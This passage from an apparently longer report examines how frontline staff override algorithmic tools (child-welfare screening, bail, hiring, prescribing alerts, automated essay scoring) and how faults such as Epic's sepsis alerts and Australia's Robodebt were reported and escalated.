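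The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use in October 2026. But a version introduced in late 2018, after the glitch, dropped the prediction of repeat reports and most of the behavioural-health data. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), workers now see the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number when a report involving a child under 16 scores 18 or more. When the score is 12 or below and every child is at least seven, the system defaults to screening the report out. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The 2020 findings may not carry over to this version, because a worker who sees only a label has less to compare with the family's file.

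### Judges who did worse than chance

Bail decisions are easier to evaluate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest before trial. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

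A lenient judge may see more misconduct than a strict one because she releases riskier people. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. Her 80 should be compared with the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. If only 11 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, her departures from the algorithm's ranking led to two extra cases.

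Nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by relying on the court's assignment of defendants to judges, which was more or less random within a given shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. They plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate and extended the trend to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for defendants below each risk-score cut-off to estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate.

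On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

These numbers depend on the extrapolation. Without any assumptions about the detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious extrapolation, which extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87% or more. The results also held when Angelova and colleagues counted only new arrests or weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just worrying about more serious crimes.

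About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as other judges and had similar amounts of experience. Luck probably doesn't explain their results, because a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Hiring managers' overrides are unusually well documented, though these managers aren't frontline practitioners in the sense used here. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant in the same pool was not hired. The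 445 managers made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. To see whether exceptions improved on it, Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location who faced similar pools of applicants. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time, a modest loss of around six days for the median worker, who stayed 99 days. If managers had good private reasons for their exceptions, those who made more of them should have had hires who stayed longer.

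A second comparison covered applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired in a later month. Green applicants who had to wait stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The gap between greens and yellows was only 4% and could be due to chance. Managers also did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, because exceptions brought no detectable gain in productivity among the workers whose output the firms measured.

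Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. Their results held when they looked only at pools with plenty of green applicants. The study also compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made fewer, so it doesn't show that making none is best.

These findings are consistent with the glitch study. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people can compensate for a broken tool, while the bail and hiring studies asked whether people improve on a working one. The same staff could catch false zeros and still make worse decisions than the tool when it ran properly. An institution deciding whether to encourage overrides has to know how often its tool fails in ways that staff can see.

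### Prescribing alerts

Prescribing software alerts prescribers to problems with allergies, drug interactions and doses. When a prescriber overrides an alert, a reviewer can later read the patient's chart to judge whether there was a good reason. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 alerts in US primary care. Prescribers overrode just over half of them, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate.

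That average combines very different rates. Reviewers approved of 92% of the overridden allergy alerts but only 12% of the overridden recommendations about patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers may know that a patient has taken a drug safely since the allergy was recorded. A kidney warning depends on a laboratory value that the computer has and the prescriber may not have checked. If a hospital told its doctors to override all alerts less often, or more often, the advice would be wrong for one of these two types.

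Inappropriate overrides were also associated with more harm. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Adrian Wong and colleagues (2018) judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. At those rates, 100 overrides would include 82 appropriate ones with about 2.2 injuries and 18 inappropriate ones with about 3.0, so appropriate overrides accounted for over 40% of these injuries. Harm can follow even an appropriate override, which is another reason to be careful with stories about single cases.

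### When hardly anyone overrides

Some public agencies have the opposite problem. In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A computer assigned the profile from a questionnaire, and a job-centre counsellor could change it. Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz (2015), in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, reported that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Poland abandoned the system in 2019.

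In Spain, police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a domestic violence victim will be attacked again. Officers may raise the risk level it assigns. In an external audit of VioGén, the Spanish organisation Eticas (2022) found that officers kept the automatic result in about 95% of cases.

| Tool | Share of outputs overridden | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing alerts, US primary care | 53% | Nanji and colleagues |
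| Allegheny "mandatory" screen-ins, 2016–18 | 39% | Allegheny County Department of Human Services |
| Bail recommendations, one US city | 18% | Angelova and colleagues |
| VioGén risk levels, Spain | about 5% | Eticas |
| Profiles of the unemployed, Poland | 0.58% | Niklas and colleagues |

A low override rate doesn't prove that staff are deferring too much, since they have little reason to override a tool that is nearly always right. But it limits how many errors they can be correcting. The Polish counsellors could have fixed every wrong profile only if the questionnaire was right about 171 of every 172 people, which is hard to believe of any method for predicting who will find work. The Spanish figure is harder to interpret, because the data don't distinguish a correct score from an unexamined one. Recorded rates can also miss quiet resistance. If a counsellor helped someone rephrase an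 answer until the computer produced a better profile, no override would be recorded.

A recommendation alone can change what people decide. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may expect more blame if the release goes badly. If so, some deference is a response to incentives, and training people to think more critically about algorithms will not remove it.

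### Doctors shown wrong advice

Field data can't easily show what would have happened if the advice had been right, but a randomised trial can. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received error-free advice, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given the flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

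The trial had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine two effects. Doctors in the flawed-advice group lost the help that correct advice would have given them, and some may also have dropped a correct diagnosis of their own. Only the second effect is automation bias in the strict sense. Doctors also cannot examine or question a patient in a written case, which is often how they find evidence that contradicts the advice.

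An earlier experiment suggests that experience protects people somewhat. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Wrong suggestions still misled the most experienced radiologists in many cases that they could probably have read correctly alone.

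### Losing the ability to disagree

If experience protects against bad advice, it matters whether people keep their skills once a tool does part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began routinely using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

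The doctors were experienced, so a lack of basic training can't explain the drop. But the study was an observational comparison of different patients over a few months, and changes in workload or in who came for examination could account for some of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors find growths without help, which is a different task from noticing that the AI has missed one. The two are probably related, since a doctor who has stopped searching the whole screen is unlikely to see what the software failed to highlight, but nobody has yet shown this directly in colonoscopy.

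### What separates good overrides from bad

People's most obvious advantage over a tool is information it lacks, and there is some direct evidence on how that information affects their decisions. Angelova and colleagues built a second model that predicted each judge's decisions from only the facts available to both the judge and the original algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have been making good use of other information. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, because the same kind of extra information made their decisions less accurate.

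A survey of the judges suggests some reasons. The better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. An institution therefore can't assume that an override is sound because the person had information that the computer lacked.

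Computers often lack information because forms leave no room for it. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' written notes with their risk assessments of the same families in Washington State. In 31.5% of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the structured assessment recorded no risk on that item. Any model trained on the assessments alone would miss those warnings. But caseworkers produced both records, and their notes can be wrong too, so the mismatch shows where people might add information but doesn't establish that they do.

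The leading explanation for the results in Allegheny is that call workers could open a family's raw record and see the history that the glitch had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this was a key factor, but they had no comparison group without that access. The county's survey makes the explanation less certain, because more than 60% of call workers said they rarely or never searched the data further when a score was high. Some had already searched. Others reasoned that the score was based on the same data, an assumption that the glitch made false.

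It is also unclear whether the tool should display its inputs. If workers had seen a zero next to "previous referrals" for a family they knew well, they might have discovered the fault within days. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might equally have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file. A controlled experiment with old cases and deliberately corrupted scores could settle this fairly cheaply.

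Earlier laboratory experiments linked time pressure to over-reliance, but the field evidence is weaker. The judges usually decided from a written report before the bail hearing, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. That may help explain why most of them did badly, but the best judges worked under the same conditions, so time cannot account for the differences between them. In Allegheny, a staff shortage in late 2017 led call workers to rely on the tool too little. Overwhelmed, they began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the score. Some reports they put in the "not serious" pile turned out a week or two later to have high scores.

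Feedback is a plausible explanation, but these studies barely test it. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn that the people they hired as exceptions were leaving early. A call worker who screens out a report may never hear what happened to the child. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more information about how their hires turn out, but they did not try it. Public scrutiny is not a good substitute. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, then went back to normal afterward. Misconduct barely changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges' decisions noticeably more accurate.

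Of these explanations, skill acquired without the tool may matter most for the future. The Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would also have corrected the glitch. Nobody has tested that, even though the county has used the tool for more than ten years. The mammography experiment supports the idea, and the colonoscopy study suggests that even established skills can fade. In the bail study, however, years on the bench did not predict which judges would do better than the algorithm. Experience probably helps most when people find out whether they were right, as radiologists often do from a biopsy but bail judges may not.

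## Reporting a fault that affects many cases

The overrides in Allegheny County did not expose the glitch behind the false scores. For a fault like that to be fixed, a worker's doubt has to reach someone who can change the tool. First she has to notice that something seems wrong and report it. Somebody then has to link her report with others like it, investigate whether they share a cause, and decide whether to fix the tool, pause it or leave it alone. Finally, the people who rely on the tool, including her, need to hear the decision.

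A report can get lost at any of these steps. A busy nurse who overrides a bad alert has solved her immediate problem, so she has little reason to spend another ten minutes reporting the alert. If she does report it and hears nothing back, she may not bother next time.

Linking reports matters because many faults are hard for one caseworker to notice. Suppose a tool normally gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and a software update doubles that to 10%. A caseworker who sees 20 outputs a week would go from about one error a week to about two, which could easily be chance. An office that collects reports on 2,000 outputs a week would go from about 100 errors to about 200, too large a rise to plausibly be chance. But the office can only detect the change if staff report errors that look like one-offs.

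### Sepsis alerts at Michigan

In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that Epic's first sepsis model was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, less than four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, attributes the decision to the committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI. The committee's chair co-wrote the letter.

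The nurses were right about the volume of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. Three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case, the hospitals had 10,159 patients in total and the model generated 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634, but alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The study applied the same alert threshold at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so its counts may differ from what nurses saw.

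Part of the rise could have occurred without any fault in the model, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and so had fewer patients who were unlikely to trigger an alert. If none of the missing patients would have triggered one, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have come to 14%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new patients who were sicker or from patients whom the model misjudged.

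Finlayson and colleagues favour the second explanation. They call the alerts spurious and attribute them to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data a model was built on and the cases it is now used on, which can make the model perform worse. In the records of past patients, fever often accompanied a serious bacterial infection, so a model built on those records treats fever as a warning sign. In April 2020, many feverish patients had a virus instead, so fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis, but it still raised the score.

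Dataset shift also has more ordinary causes. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, routine updates that change how the records system defines a variable, and payment incentives that affect which diagnoses doctors write down. COVID-19 was easy to notice because it changed the wards within weeks, but a new billing rule could degrade a model just as badly without giving any nurse a reason to suspect a problem.

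However, the 24-hospital study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show that the extra alerts were false. More than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have correctly identified people in danger. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had mostly designed their response to an alert for bacterial sepsis, and antibiotics don't treat a virus.

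Michigan does well on two of the four tests for a catch. The nurses seem to have noticed the problem before any formal monitor did, and the hospital changed something as a result. The other two tests depend on what the fault was. If there were more alerts than the wards could respond to, the later count confirms it and the nurses identified the fault exactly, but if the alerts had become less accurate, the case is unresolved. Reviewing the charts of patients who triggered alerts that April could have settled the question and would also have shown whether the pause delayed anyone's treatment.

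The model had problems before the pandemic. The best-known outside evaluation, published in 2021, used data from Michigan patients in late 2018 and 2019. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of hospital stays. COVID-19 may therefore have made an already weak model intolerable.

The pause was also temporary, and the committee had authority only over Michigan. Michigan later went back to using the first model's alerts until it switched to the second version, apparently in late 2024. More than 100 health care organisations still used the less accurate original in August 2025, according to an Epic count reported in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of the second version. Staff at a hospital elsewhere would probably have learned of the pause from a journal, if at all, and would then have had to persuade their own managers.

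### Misscored essays in Massachusetts

A much smaller fault affected essay scores on the MCAS, Massachusetts's state exam for pupils, in 2025. A computer scores the essays using examples that people have already scored. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores didn't match the essays. The teacher told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then rescored three essays. Two were off by one or two points, which could have been ordinary disagreement between graders. The third had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

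After the state's education department heard about the problem, its testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department blamed a temporary technical issue and said it had resolved the matter by early August. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays had received wrong scores.

That is one essay in about 540. If the errors had been spread evenly, only about one class of 25 in every 21 would have contained one, so most teachers could have checked every essay and found nothing. (The department described the effect as one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten each.)

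The state also had people score 10% of the essays as a formal check on the computer's scores. If that sample was random and covered the period of the fault, it included about 140 of the bad scores. But those would have been scattered among the sample's 75,000 essays, and graders often disagree by a point or two, so the average gap between human and computer scores would barely have changed. The teacher could suspect a fault from a single decent essay that scored zero.

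The schedule also helped, because Massachusetts gives districts preliminary results and a *discrepancy period* in which to challenge them before they become final. *MCAS Early Release Data* (2026), a set of slides from the state education department (DESE), explains the timetable for the following year. Schools could see the essays and scores over the summer and report discrepancies in August, before the official results came out in September. Until then schools had to keep the scores confidential, which gave the state time to correct them before anyone used them to compare schools.

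The slides also suggest that the Lowell complaint did not fit the official process well. The state's online tool for reporting discrepancies lists problems such as wrong pupil identification numbers, medical absences and duplicate records, but not an essay score that looks too low. If the 2025 tool was similar, the report got through because people in the district passed it on anyway, and an official who kept strictly to the list might have turned it away.

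Of the cases considered here, this is the clearest example of a professional catching a fault. The teacher reported that scores were wrong, the department confirmed it, and the essays got new scores. The only real doubt is about timing, since Boston.com does not report whether other districts also complained.

### Rescoring requests in Texas

Texas has a more formal route for challenging scores, and schools have begun to use it heavily. Since December 2023 a computer has scored most written answers on the state's STAAR tests. Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reports the number of requests for reading tests:

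| Spring | Rescoring requests |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 |
| 2025 | 21,620 |
| 2026 | 64,489 |

After the 2026 reviews the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. The rate could be this high even if the computer is not often wrong, because the state's rules allow a review to raise a score but never to lower one. If two equally good graders disagree about 40% of essays, and the second is as likely to be harsher as more generous, rescoring would raise 20% of scores even though nothing was wrong with the first grader. Schools also choose which tests to send, and they naturally choose ones that look underscored.

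In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. According to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring can show whether a computer and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. By that reasoning, a raised score alone doesn't pass the first test for a catch.

The 2026 figures also provide little evidence that the computer is the main problem. It had given 58% of the scores that the state later raised, and people had given the other 42%. Since the computer scores roughly three-quarters of written answers, a score given by a person was about twice as likely to be raised. This comparison is unfair to the human graders because, as The Austin Chronicle explains, the computer passes them the answers it cannot score with confidence. It also depends on which answers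 schools chose to challenge.

In 2025 Dallas challenged the scores of about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% came back with higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases the score rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools challenged, compared with 28% of challenged tests in all grades. Ordinary disagreement between graders is unlikely to produce such large changes in one grade level.

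Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked what had happened in third grade. The state agency had told a different district that discrepancies reflect the variability of judging writing and are not caused by automated scoring. That general explanation doesn't answer her question. The agency could answer it better by rescoring a random sample of third-grade essays, including ones that no school had challenged, and allowing scores to fall as well as rise.

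Texas officials stress that corrections are rare, affecting less than 0.5% of all open-ended answers on reading tests in 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). More than 3.2 million students took those tests, so schools challenged at most about 2% of them. The 0.5% includes only errors that somebody looked for, so the true share of errors could be higher.

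The cost of a rescore affects who requests one. The state charges $50 if the score doesn't change. If Dallas paid for every unsuccessful request in 2025, its bill was about $176,000. At Thomas Jefferson High School, 22 of 59 challenged tests received higher scores, and seven students moved from failing English to passing. The school's principal doubted that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, would have risked the $50 themselves.

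The state's own checks found more errors than the schools did. Menchaca (2026) reports in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* that an annual review gave extra credit to about 27,200 students in 2026, roughly twice the number of scores raised at schools' request. All of the review's changes involved short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, which the automated scoring engine had not graded. Teachers and superintendents worried about the computer's essay scores could easily have overlooked a bigger problem elsewhere in the test.

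### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that used tax data to reclaim supposed overpayments from people on welfare. It began in 2015, and frontline staff identified its central flaw by early 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019.

The flaw was in how the scheme calculated fortnightly earnings. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures could cover a whole year. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called *income averaging*. A woman who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half, would have an annual income of $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. Even if she truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, the calculation would imply that she had hidden $500 every fortnight and had to pay money back.

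Before Robodebt, officials treated such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payment records. Under Robodebt, the department could act on the tax data without confirming them, and recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money.

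Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw how averaging affected individual files. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and to a help desk for compliance staff to warn that averaging would create debts that people did not owe, and that her managers wanted staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists". The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reconstructs the internal warnings, including Taylor's, from the 2023 findings of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

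A year later, in February 2017, Taylor wrote to warn Kathryn Campbell, head of the Department of Human Services, that she was being misled, according to the Canberra Times. Campbell had emailed staff in January to say that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts, which Taylor knew was wrong. After she wrote, senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired in July, convinced that nothing would change.

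Other staff at Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had similar experiences. In Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*, workers describe being told repeatedly that the system was working as intended. Luke Baker, a review officer until 2017, told the commission that he could find no rationale for the debts. The debt team had previously explained each one, but those explanations were now missing. A reviewer in his position could tell that something was wrong but had less material to prove it.

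The commission found that the scheme neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law on calculating income. In its report, it called Taylor "absolutely correct", as the Goulburn Post noted, and said it was a shame that nobody had listened to people of her calibre. Her case therefore passes the first and third tests for a catch. It is weaker on the second, because government lawyers had raised doubts in draft advice before the scheme began, although she wrote months before the heavy public criticism of late 2016. It fails the fourth, because nobody corrected anything as a result of what she wrote.

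Part of the explanation is that her first report went to people who could not change the scheme. A supervisor and a help desk can explain the rules to staff, but this rule came from a budget measure that Cabinet had approved. The secretary had far more power, but also much more at stake in the scheme. The designers had also meant the system to average people's income, which may be why managers could keep answering complaints about averaging by saying that it worked as intended.

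The department also discouraged criticism. SBS reports that a later inquiry into officials' conduct described the senior leadership as intimidating and found that leaders often saw criticism as an obstacle to delivering government policy. Some staff were still afraid when the commission held its hearings years later. Johnson (2023) describes late submissions from workers who said they had known the debts were illegal but would not give their names for fear of repercussions. Such accounts are hard to check, but they match the testimony of those who spoke openly.

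Outside bodies had concerns that could have been linked with Taylor's. The tax office wrote to the department in December 2016 about the use of its data, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, investigated the scheme in 2017. But Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had intentionally misled officers of a second department in 2015, while those officers were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Taylor's evidence might have helped the Ombudsman, but she had raised her concerns only inside her own department.

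The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three and a half years after Taylor first wrote to the help desk. Its top lawyer had found the scheme unlawful. In a test case brought by a recipient, the government also agreed to a court order stating that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. By then, the scheme had raised an estimated $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report.

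### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A correct decision can also fail to reach the person who is about to act. On 20 October 2025, software that scans security cameras for guns flagged a 16-year-old pupil who was holding a crisp packet outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. According to the principal's letter to families, the district's school safety department reviewed the alert, confirmed that there was no weapon and cancelled it, but the principal reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. The principal apparently hadn't seen the cancellation. Police arrived and, by the pupil's account, approached him with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him. They searched him and found no weapon.

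This case shows how much depends on the last of the six steps. The safety department's reviewers noticed the error, investigated it and quickly made the right decision, but this didn't help the pupil because the principal was still acting on the original alert. Omnilert, which makes the software, acknowledged a false positive but said the process had functioned as intended. That may be a fair description of the review, but a process meant to stop a false alert from causing harm has to include telling everyone who received the alert that it was false. The case differs from the usual frontline pushback because reviewing alerts was the department's job, and it concerned only a single output.

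A cancellation therefore has to go to everyone who received the alert, and someone has to check that anyone who has already called the police knows about it. Hospitals face a similar problem when they pause a model. If nobody tells ward staff about the pause, a nurse may take the absence of alerts to mean that her patients are safe.

### Why some reports worked

The Michigan nurses and the Lowell teacher could see the problem without special access to data. The nurses saw a sudden rise in alerts, and the teacher could compare the essay with its score. But Taylor could see her problem too, often with evidence in the file, so a visible error is not enough.

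She lacked a recipient who was both able and willing to act. Michigan had a committee that governed clinical AI and could switch off the alerts itself. The Lowell report went through a principal and district leaders to a state department that could order its contractor to rescore essays. Both routes were short and ended with someone whose job included fixing the problem. Naming a help desk as the recipient is of little use if its staff can only repeat the policy.

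A deadline helped in Massachusetts because correcting the scores after they became official in September would have been more embarrassing and disruptive. Officials had no such deadline for answering Taylor, so they could go on "considering" her suggestions until she retired. Michigan managed without a formal deadline, perhaps because the burden on nurses was growing every week and the committee could not easily put off a decision.

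How much each institution had to give up to fix the fault may have mattered more than any of this. Michigan could restart its alerts at any time, and Massachusetts had to rescore about 0.2% of its essays. If Campbell had accepted Taylor's argument, the government would have had to give up a savings measure and probably refund money it had already collected. Better feedback processes for frontline staff, which the Royal Commission recommended, would have made it harder to claim that nobody knew, but they might not have changed the decision. There are too few cases here to separate the effect of the channel's design from the effect of how much the institution had to give up.

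The Texas process shows that a channel can have a clear recipient with the power to make corrections and still do little about the underlying tool. Reviewers can change any score that a school challenges, but they handle each test separately. They can correct thousands of scores without anyone asking whether the errors have a common cause, as the third-grade results suggest some did. To turn these overrides into escalation, somebody would have to be responsible for looking at the requests together and have the authority to pause the scoring engine.

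Taylor told Campbell that she had only raised her concerns in-house. When the people in charge of a system are committed to the feature that staff object to, reporting the fault to them again is unlikely to work, and staff may have to find a way to pressure them.

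## Refusing a system collectively

When Colleen Taylor objected to Robodebt, her department could tell her it was considering her suggestions and carry on. An employer finds that harder when staff object together. It can discipline one nurse who ignores an alert more easily than several hundred who have signed the same petition. Groups attract reporters, and a union can pay for the lawyers and experts needed to obtain documents. Some union contracts also oblige managers to discuss a new tool, as one did at UC Davis before the BioButton pilot. A group also has bargaining power, so an employer may change a tool to end a strike even if it thinks the complaints are wrong.

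Collective action also mixes objections to a tool with concerns about jobs, pay, workload and control over professional work. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the picket line outside NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital that winter. Most signs were about fair pay and greedy bosses, but some read "Ask for a real nurse" or "Pay me like one of your AI robots". The sign about robots' pay doesn't address whether AI works, and the one about real nurses could be about patients' safety, nurses' jobs or both.

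### Judging the claim apart from the motive

Such objections can serve workers' own interests and still be valid. The Cicero Institute, a conservative American think tank, has drafted a model law that would license AI systems to replace clinicians. According to AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, an article from a union that represents teachers and nurses, the draft would also outlaw rules that protect a health profession's boundaries, market share or economic interests. Health workers fear that hospitals would use this language against staffing requirements. A minimum staffing rule does protect nurses' jobs, but it may also protect patients.

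Motive matters when the complaint is the only evidence. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new tools are seriously faulty. Staff with nothing at stake complain about 12 of the faulty tools and 8 of the 80 sound ones, so 60% of their complaints are right. Staff who fear for their jobs complain about 18 of the faulty tools and 48 of the sound ones, so only 27% of their complaints are right. A manager has good reason to trust each complaint from the second group less. But that group also reported 18 of the faulty tools instead of 12, and a manager who ignored them would miss all 18.

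The numbers are invented, but they suggest treating a self-interested complaint as a reason to look at the tool. The motive matters much less once somebody has looked. If a nurse shows that a tool recorded an impossible heart rate, the record is wrong whether or not she fears for her job. Her motive can still affect which errors she collects, so a folder of real mistakes doesn't show how often the tool makes them. Someone without a stake in the answer has to check a random sample of outputs and compare them with what staff would have done without the tool. The employer that bought the tool and the company that sold it also have a stake.

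Such a check cannot settle an objection about values, so the employer has to answer it with reasons. Even when staff are right about a tool's errors, they may be wrong about the remedy, because the tool might need an editor or a new threshold rather than the removal the union wants.

### The Stanford vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, used an algorithm to choose who would get its first 5,000 COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of the doses were for residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). The hospital's approximately 1,300 residents and fellows often worked 80 or more hours a week, and it was recruiting them for its COVID-19 intensive care teams. Some of the senior doctors ahead of them in the queue were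 working from home.

Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident explained the fault to colleagues. The calculation used each person's assigned "location", which residents didn't have, and they also lost out because they were young. Giving priority to older staff was defensible, since older people were much more likely to die of COVID-19. The missing location is harder to defend because it seems to have made doctors who worked all over the hospital look less exposed than they were, much as the glitch in Allegheny County made families with long histories look as if they had none.

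The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on the night of Thursday 17 December, and residents protested the next morning. They chose a door where the hospital was staging a photo opportunity for journalists covering the first vaccinations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020). The newspaper put the crowd at a few dozen, while later reports put it at more than 200. One resident spoke to the newspaper only anonymously, for fear of retaliation. Stanford apologised that Friday and promised to revise the plan immediately. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020) reported that by 24 December Stanford had a new method that gave more weight to clinical exposure to the virus.

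The residents objected because they wanted the vaccine for themselves, but they were right. Anyone could check the count of seven, and it is hard to think of a sensible policy that would produce it. Their self-interest may even have helped, because people who had already been promised a dose had little reason to study the list.

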